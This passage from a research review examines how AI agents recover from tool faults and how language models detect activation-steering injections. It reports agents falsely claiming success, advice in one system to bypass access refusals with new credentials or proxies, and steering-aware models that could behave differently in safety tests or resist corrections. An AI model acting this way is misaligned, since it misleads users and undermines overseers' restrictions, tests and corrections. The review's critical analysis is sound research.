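| Untrained | 23.8% | 37.7% | 49.9% | 21.8% |
| Trained on successful runs (ToolBench) | 32.8% | 33.5% | 51.4% | 49.2% |
| Trained on corrected tool calls (ToolReflect) | 65.9% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 56.3% |
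| Second model suggests remedies (CRITIC) | 76.3% | 81.7% | 89.9% | 63.4% |
| PALADIN without the look-up | 61.4% | 73.3% | 81.2% | 48.6% |
| PALADIN | 89.7% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 79.8% |

Training on successful runs raised Gemma's task success rate from 24 to 57 per cent but its recovery rate by only 9 points. Qwen's task success rate rose by 23 points, while its recovery rate fell slightly.

PALADIN had the highest recovery rate with all four models, but without the look-up it did worse than CRITIC with each of them. In Vuddanti and colleagues' version of CRITIC, a second model checks each tool call and chooses from a list of prepared remedies. The list is available 70 per cent of the time, and the agent gets no recovery training. A good list of remedies may therefore help recovery at least as much as 50,000 training examples. Panthi and Abdelfattah's notices likewise helped agents only when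 the notices listed tools to try next. The tests did not include an untrained agent with PALADIN's look-up, which would be the best comparison.

Recovery also takes extra steps. With Gemma, the efficiency scores correspond to about 3.2 steps per task for PALADIN and 2.1 for the untrained agent, which often gave up or claimed success early.

### GPT-5 as teacher, tool and judge

GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results, using guidelines that describe the expected response to each fault. An agent trained on GPT-5's recoveries has an advantage in these tests because it has learned the kind of response that the grading favours. Unlike Kaynar and colleagues' tests with real files, these tests have no independent record of the correct answers to correct GPT-5's grading mistakes.

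PALADIN's rates of recovery and false success are also hard to reconcile. With Gemma, it failed to recover from 10.3 per cent of failures, yet it falsely claimed success after 17.5 per cent. With AM-Thinking, the figures are 3.9 and 11.4 per cent. If both measures cover the same failures, the grader must have counted some runs as recoveries even though the agent falsely claimed success. An agent might, for instance, respond properly to a timeout and then invent the result, so a high recovery rate does not mean that users got true answers.

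The second benchmark, ToolReflectEval, adds less support than it seems to. For Gemma, Qwen and AM-Thinking, 14 of the 15 recovery rates of the complete systems equal 96 per cent of the corresponding PaladinEval rates to two decimal places. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to match so closely, and Vuddanti and colleagues do not explain the pattern. Other researchers would need to rerun the test before it could count as independent confirmation.

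PaladinEval includes some tasks without faults, but there are no separate results for them. We therefore don't know whether the training made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, as fault-aware training did with the healthy Go1 robots, or how often the agents reported a fault when there was none.

Separate results for quiet faults are also missing. The injection program can produce partial results and silent failures, but the published scores combine all types of fault. An agent could reach a high average by handling timeouts and server errors well, even if it accepted most wrong values.

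### New tools with familiar errors

Vuddanti and colleagues claim that PALADIN retains 95.2 per cent of its recovery performance on unseen tool APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a service. If this applied to Gemma, its recovery rate would fall from about 90 to 85 per cent. The 95.2 per cent figure appears in the abstract and the list of contributions, but no table shows how the researchers calculated it.

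According to an appendix, this test used held-out tools but kept the same simulator and classes of error. If an unfamiliar weather service times out, the remedy for timeouts in the bank still applies. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the test put known kinds of fault in new places. Most of the remaining failures involved login procedures specific to one tool, or results spread over several pages.

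The paper also describes a set of tasks with errors that are missing from the dictionary. This would be a harder test, although an error missing from the dictionary can still belong to a familiar class. But 11 of the 12 results given for unseen errors match the main table to one decimal place. The twelfth, Gemma's task success rate, is 87.4 per cent in the text and 78.4 in the table, perhaps another case of swapped digits. PALADIN's results therefore provide no clear evidence about new kinds of error.

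### Training on faults as they happen

PALADIN learns from a fixed set of written recoveries. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that examples prepared beforehand stop matching a model's mistakes, because those mistakes change during training. It therefore simulates errors during reinforcement learning, while the agent is making its own attempts. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The researchers restore situations in which the model itself has failed, and a stronger model writes the recovery from there.

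In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents with tools that fail, cut off their output or return misleading information, and with simulated users who make unclear or changing requests. Training began without these disturbances, and the program added more whenever the agent did nearly as well with them as without. On a noisy shop-assistant benchmark, Qwen3-8B completed 24.1 per cent of the tasks before this training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 31.8 per cent, and training with disturbances raised it to 36.4 per cent. More than half of the improvement came from practice at the tasks. The researchers also report gains on benchmarks without disturbances.

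Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most informative results on separate fault types in *Bench2Robust*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 937 customer-service tasks and tested it on 402 others. Each tool call had a 40 per cent chance of a fault, with at most five random faults per task. The agent could also receive written guidance containing alternative tools, rules for retrying and estimates of how often it had recovered from each error in earlier runs.

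Without either kind of help, the model completed 20.1 per cent of the tasks with faults. Training alone raised this to 26.4 per cent, guidance alone to 36.9 and both together to 40.8. Guidance again helped more than training. Neither measurably reduced the success rate on tasks without faults, which stayed at about 64 per cent.

The table shows the success rates for some of the nine types of fault:

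| Fault | Neither | Guidance | Guidance and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Access refused | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Outdated values | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Wrong values | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

Guidance helped most with explicit errors and slightly reduced success when tools returned wrong values. The combination did better on all three quiet faults, but this doesn't prove that the agent recognised them. For example, a wrong price may not affect whether the agent cancels the right order.

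All nine fault types also occurred in training. The benefit persisted at a new severity, when the researchers reduced the fault rate from 40 to 5 per cent. On tasks from other fields, the trained agent without guidance improved by at most 2.7 points. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of these small differences could be due to chance.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) also gives reason for caution about guidance. Gupta ran agents in a working installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects, and checked the files they left behind. In the main experiment, recovery advice did not clearly improve on a neutral reminder, and in one comparison it lowered the success rate by 8.3 points. A revised version of the advice raised the success rate by about 10 points on six related tasks. GPT-4o mini improved with the revision, but the more capable Sol and Claude already completed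 all the recoverable tasks. The benefits measured on small models may therefore be much smaller for the strongest ones.

### Faults left out of training

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 16 kinds of disturbance, including typing errors in requests, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. They deliberately left out errors that occur only when a tool runs, such as timeouts and garbled output, and then tested the model on six such errors.

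After ordinary reinforcement learning, these errors reduced the model's accuracy by 31.5 points. After training on disturbances, they reduced it by 23.1 points, about 27 per cent less. However, they reduced the original model's accuracy by only 23.7 points, so training on disturbances may mostly have prevented the larger drop that training on clean data would have caused. Accuracy after an error, calculated from the same results, was 37 per cent for the original model, 32 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 41 per cent after training on disturbances.

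Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying. Among 1,194 tests with a runtime error, the model gave up without another call in 240, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to 462. About half of its second calls were right, slightly more than before. The model could have behaved this way without learning anything about timeouts.

A smaller experiment tested how much the choice of training faults matters. When the training data included only typing errors and confusing tool lists, accuracy with misleading tool descriptions rose from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. When a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3 per cent. Training on the other faults alone therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement. Dropout2D likewise gave image classifiers only partial protection against stuck pixels.

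### Learning to stop

An agent could improve its score on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark by learning to persist when, in real use, it should stop. When a tool refuses access, the benchmark still gives full marks for a correct second call and none for telling the user about the refusal. Woo and colleagues classify stopping as the right response to such an error, because repeating the call cannot provide the missing permission.

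PALADIN has conflicting instructions for handling a refusal. Under its catalogue of errors, the agent should end the task and report the missing permission. But the printed part of the dictionary includes advice to generate new credentials and, if a proxy server is the obstacle, to change its settings or use another one. An agent that follows this advice may bypass a deliberate restriction, as with the locked files in Kaynar and colleagues' tests.

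In Bench2Robust, up to a quarter of the training tasks in each phase had no working route to a solution, and the right response was to pass the problem on. The reward for an unfinished task is

R = 0.3 · (required actions taken / all required actions) · rep

where rep is 1 unless the agent repeats itself. Three identical calls halve the reward and four reduce it to zero. This discourages an agent from repeating one call endlessly, but an honest report earns no more than a false claim of success. Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might have taught the agent to give up too early. They acknowledge that their results do not establish that the agent learned when to stop, and that training for persistence could lead to excessive retrying.

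A simple calculation shows how the reward for stopping affects when an agent should continue. Suppose a working route exists with probability q, and the agent completes the task in 80 per cent of those cases. If success earns a reward of 1, continuing earns 0.8q on average. If stopping earns nothing, continuing is better however unlikely success is. If stopping instead earns s, but only when no route exists, it earns s(1 − q) on average. With s = 1, stopping is better when q is below 56 per cent. With s = 0.3, it is better only when q is below 27 per cent. Somebody has to choose s, and a sensible value for searching a catalogue may be far too low for transferring money.

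The simulator would also have to include the harm that retrying can cause. In Bench2Robust, a call that times out never takes effect, so repeating it is always safe. Chen and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. An agent trained under it has no reason to check whether a payment went through before sending it again. To teach that check, developers would need to simulate timeouts where the payment had gone through, and penalise the agent for paying twice.

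## Language models trained to notice disturbances in their own activations

When a tool fails, an agent's only evidence is the text that comes back. A fault inside the language model instead changes the numbers from which the model computes its next word, so the model can recognise the fault only from those numbers or from odd results in its own output.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update it one after another. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Researchers can create an artificial fault by adding another list of numbers, a vector, partway through:

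h′ = h + α·v

Here h is a token's activations after a chosen layer, v is the injected vector, and α sets its strength. To get v, researchers usually record the model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about satellites", subtract the average for many other words, and use the difference as a vector for the concept of satellites.

Engineers already use this technique, called activation steering, to change how a model behaves, for instance to make it flatter users less. It is also a convenient fault for experiments because the researchers know exactly where it is and how strong it is. The text stays the same, so the model can't detect the fault from the wording.

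Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic showed in 2025 that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect that a concept had been injected into their activations and name it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did both in about 20 per cent of trials and almost never reported an injection when there was none. Later studies tested whether smaller models can do this and whether training helps.

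### Why "yes" can be misleading

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected a vector while Llama 3.1 8B read a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. They compared the scores it gave "YES" and "NO" as possible next tokens, and counted any shift towards "YES" as a detection. By this measure, the model detected 97.3 per cent of the strongest injections made in its first layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

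The researchers then made the same injections but asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest injection in the first layer moved the scores towards "YES" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on these control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question, so the apparent detections are not evidence that the model recognised a fault.

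Tests without an injection can't expose this bias, because it only appears when there is an injection. A model could therefore raise no false alarms without recognising anything.

### Asking where the disturbance is

Hahami and colleagues used two other tests in which a general push towards "yes" doesn't help. In one, the localisation test, the model reads ten short sentences, one with an injected vector, and gives the number of that sentence. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The injection goes into each sentence in turn, so a preference for certain numbers doesn't help either.

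In the strength comparison, the model reads two sentences with injections of different strengths, such as 3 and 7, and picks the one with the stronger injection. The researchers then swap the strengths and repeat the question. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

Without any special training, Llama 3.1 8B did well on both tests when the injection was in an early layer. It located up to 88 per cent of injections in layer 2 and 76 per cent in layer 3, but from layer 11 onwards it was no better than chance. On the strength comparison, its best score was 83 per cent, in layer 3, and it averaged 47 per cent across layers 15 to 30.

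Hahami and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of layers that remain after the injection. A model's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and they respond to the disturbance almost immediately. After an injection in layer 2, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention to the disturbed sentence more than to any other. Turning this signal into an answer takes longer. In a version with five sentences, the answer that the activations favoured was right in 28 per cent of cases at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. The later layers also gradually cancel the disturbance, so a late injection leaves the model little time to produce an answer.

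In both tests, the model is told that there is a disturbance and cannot answer "none". The tests therefore measure how well a model can locate or compare faults, but not whether it would report a fault without being told there is one.

### Introspection Fine-Tuning

In July 2026, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, turned the localisation test into a training method. A program makes each example from the model's own disturbed activations:

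1. It picks ten sentences from a bank of 100 and chooses one of them to disturb.
2. It picks a concept, a layer and a strength of 1, 2, 5 or 10.
3. It runs the model on the ten sentences and adds the concept's vector to the activations of the chosen one.
4. It adjusts the model to make the number of that sentence more likely.

The loss is

L = −log p(i)

where p(i) is the probability that the model gives to the correct number, i. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. The researchers used low-rank adaptation with the same rank and scale as PALADIN, but only 1,000 examples in each of three rounds.

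They tested three Llama models on 50 concepts that they had left out of training. The table gives the average accuracy over all tested layers and strengths:

| Model | Localisation before | Localisation after | Strength comparison before | Strength comparison after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

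The averages include many layers in which the untrained models did no better than chance, so they are far below the 88 per cent that the 8B model reached in its best layer.

The smallest model improved most, perhaps because of the layers used in training. The published settings list six layers between 0 and 15, which span the whole of the 1B model but only half of the 8B model. If the researchers used the same list for all three models, the 8B model never trained on faults in its later layers. Varying the layer matters, since the 1B model's average reached only 28.2 per cent when every injection in training was in layer 3.

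Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transfers to the strength comparison, which was not part of the training. In a variant that also trained the 1B model to name the concept, its score on this test rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, but guessing would score 50 per cent. The untrained model therefore tended to choose the more weakly disturbed sentence, and training may mainly have removed this tendency. The evidence of transfer is better at the best combination of layer and strengths, where accuracy rose from about 50 to 100 per cent.

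Training on random noise instead of concept vectors transferred poorly to concept injections. The 1B model trained this way located only 14.9 per cent of them. The researchers did not test whether a model trained on concept vectors can locate random noise.

The training had little effect on other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 1B model's score fell from 49.1 to 46.7 per cent and the 8B model's from 69.6 to 67.7. However, every training example contained a disturbed sentence, so the models never practised reporting that nothing was wrong, and the study does not give a false-alarm rate.

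### Training a model to raise an alarm

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report whether anything had been injected into their activations. The first version of the study covered one model with seven billion parameters, and a 2026 revision extended it to seven models with up to 70 billion.

They injected vectors into the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the injection and name its concept. The other half trained it to avoid false reports, using undisturbed prompts, random noise and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. The results for some of the models on 121 new concepts were:

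| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models raised a false alarm in the main test's 125 undisturbed trials. But in a separate test of Gemma with injections at different tokens, the false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 per cent. If real disturbances were rare, most alarms at that rate would be false, as with the supervisors of image classifiers.

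Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a formula from signal detection to predict which injections a model can detect:

SNR = α·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose v has length 1 and the activations normally vary by about 2 along its direction. At strength 8, the ratio is 4, so the injection stands out clearly. If the normal variation were 16, the ratio would be 0.5, and the injection would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an unusual prompt. This fits the sharp threshold they measured in Gemma, where detection rose from 0 per cent at strength 0.5 to 56 per cent at strength 1 and 94 per cent at strength 2.

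Strength alone is not enough, because the formula describes a detector that knows which direction to check. The researchers computed vectors in several other ways and scaled them all to the same length. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that a vector points in the same direction as the training vectors, and 0 means that it is at right angles to them:

| Method of computing the vector | Similarity to training vectors | Detected |
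|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model had therefore learned to recognise a family of directions, and it missed equally large disturbances outside that family. Training had also taught it to report no injection when the disturbance was random noise. This makes sense for a steering detector, but a model that has to recognise failing hardware may need to report random noise.

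### Side effects of detection training

The training harmed other abilities more than Introspection Fine-Tuning did. Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. The Qwen models lost less. The researchers recovered some of Gemma's abilities by scaling down the trained changes. At 90 per cent of full strength, Gemma still detected every injection in their test and solved 33.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. At 50 per cent, it solved 78.1 per cent of the problems but detected only 43 per cent of injections.

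Detecting an injection also didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked the models 150 factual questions while injecting vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer. Training made all five models give the injected answer more often. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. Strong injections often made the untrained models incoherent, whereas the trained models tended to give the wrong answer in fluent sentences, which a user would find harder to recognise as faulty.

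Training also weakened safety behaviour. With no injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 per cent of a set of harmful requests before training and 23 per cent afterwards. Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute this partly to fine-tuning itself, which can erode a model's refusals even when the training examples are unrelated to refusal.

### How a model detects an injection

Macar and colleagues studied detection in Gemma 3 27B, mostly without extra training. They asked the model a yes-or-no question, so they had to account for the possibility that injections simply make the model more likely to answer "yes".

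If this push came from a single direction in the activations, swapping the vectors' components along that direction should swap their detection rates. When the researchers replaced this component of often-detected vectors with that of rarely detected ones, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. When they kept the component and replaced everything else, detection fell almost as far, to 44.4 per cent. They also injected the difference between two often-detected concepts, and then its exact opposite. A push along one direction could not produce "yes" in both cases, but the model detected both in 23.3 per cent of pairs.

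The researchers propose that the model answers "no" by default and that an injection can switch this off. Certain components, called gate features, promote "no" and are most active when nothing is disturbed. Hundreds of thousands of other components each respond weakly to particular kinds of injection and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their undisturbed values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Removing the components that most strongly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect.

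This is good evidence against a simple bias towards answering "yes". But suppressing a general tendency to answer "no" could also affect answers to other questions, so control questions remain the most direct test. Hahami and colleagues note that Lindsey asked such questions in his study of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. The bias in Llama 3.1 8B may not occur in much larger models.

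The same circuit may explain why detection often fails. For 258 of the 500 concepts, Gemma detected the injection in less than 32 per cent of trials, and for many of these the gates stayed too active. Gemma also did worse when the prompt asked only whether anything was unusual, without mentioning injections. Removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent but also raised false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A small amount of training worked better. The researchers used both disturbed and undisturbed examples to train a single vector to add to Gemma's activations. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes the model more ready to report a signal it already has.

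Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added "none" to the possible answers in a localisation test. This allowed them to measure false alarms too:

| Model | Injections located correctly | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

These results are favourable because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model located best. The results also depended heavily on the labels used for the ten positions. When the positions were labelled with digits in random order, Llama raised a false alarm in 26 of 30 undisturbed trials.

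Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads with different functions. One or two "router" heads help select the position the model reports, while 32 "gate" heads influence whether it reports any position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their undisturbed state, the model often answered "none" even though the router heads still carried the location, so a model can hold information about a fault without reporting it.

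An outside program may be able to read this information directly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the activations of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public copies from each stage of its training. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end, the classifier was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. Even before any training, when the network's weights were random, the classifier found the disturbed sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing.

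Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can pass the localisation test without any general ability to inspect its own computations. The injections in this comparison were also four times as large as a typical activation. The result is still encouraging for fault detection, because a classifier outside the model doesn't change the model's weights and so avoids the side effects of fine-tuning.

### Noticing without being asked

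All of these detection tests prompt the model to look for a disturbance, but a real fault would come without a prompt. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, August 2026) tested whether models notice changes to their own answers without being told to look for them. As a model wrote, a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. This fault is in the output rather than the activations, so the model could see the wrong word in its own answer.

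Cetoli tested 19 open models with 100 questions and 101 replacement words or phrases. Three of the models also judged the answers by majority vote. Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 per cent of answers remarked on an odd word, while 62 to 97 per cent became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on it. Between 12 and 48 per cent still contained the correct answer.

The models stated that a word had been replaced in fewer than one answer in 1,000. They usually gave a false explanation instead, such as a typo by the user or a joke of their own. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B once wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" before correcting itself to Canberra.

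Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, so a higher value means the model was less certain of that token. Surprisal rose after the replacements in all 19 models, but the models with the largest rise did not comment most often. It rose by 0.54 in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on an odd word in 13 per cent of its answers, and by only 0.18 in Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 46 per cent.

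Cetoli describes the rise as evidence that every model registers the change internally. However, any strange word makes the text that follows harder to predict, whether or not the model treats the word as a fault. The test was also harsh, because the program kept replacing "the" while the models tried to explain what was wrong, and one answer came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

### From an alarm to a fallback

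None of the models trained to detect injections had a degraded mode. They reported the disturbance and, in the factual test, kept giving wrong answers.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a fallback in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They injected vectors for unrelated topics at every token while models answered questions. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability but began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the injection continued.

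Such restarts were rare. The 70B model restarted in 7.4 per cent of answers and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent, while four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1 per cent. No restarts occurred in 7,892 answers without an injection. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the 70B model's rate of successful restarts to 14.8 per cent.

The restarts seem to depend largely on what the model reads in its own answer. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an undisturbed model the off-topic text, it corrected itself more often than the disturbed model did, and about 95 per cent of its corrections worked, compared with about half of the disturbed model's. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but no more successfully. Like the agents that learned to retry after tool errors, it may have learned to restart without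 getting better at recognising when and how to do so.

A developer could build a more deliberate fallback around a detector. When the detector detects a disturbance, the system could discard the answer, since detection alone doesn't protect it, and rerun the request on a separate copy of the model. The separate copy matters if the cause is a corrupted parameter, because the damaged model would repeat the fault. If the detector is triggered again, the system could decline to answer or pass the request to a person.

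It is uncertain whether a detector trained on injected vectors would recognise such a fault. In the localisation test, the model can compare one disturbed sentence with nine normal ones. A corrupted weight can affect every token, so the model may have no normal sentence to use for comparison. A bad software update that changes many weights would be even harder to recognise, because it could also alter the detector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa list awareness of such updates as a possible ability but did not test it.

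The evidence on less specific disturbances is mixed. Zou and colleagues' models could not locate random vectors. But Rubin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fornasiere and colleagues in which OLMo models learned to locate random noise and dropout, which sets some activations to zero. Dropout is closer to a broken processing unit than a concept vector is, but it is still a disturbance that researchers apply to selected text.

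Developers also have to decide which disturbances count as faults. They sometimes steer models on purpose, for instance in safety tests that depend on the model not detecting the steering. A model trained to detect steering could behave differently in such a test, and one that resisted steering could undo a useful correction. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish harmful steering from beneficial steering, so a fallback triggered by all steering would also interrupt the developers' own work.
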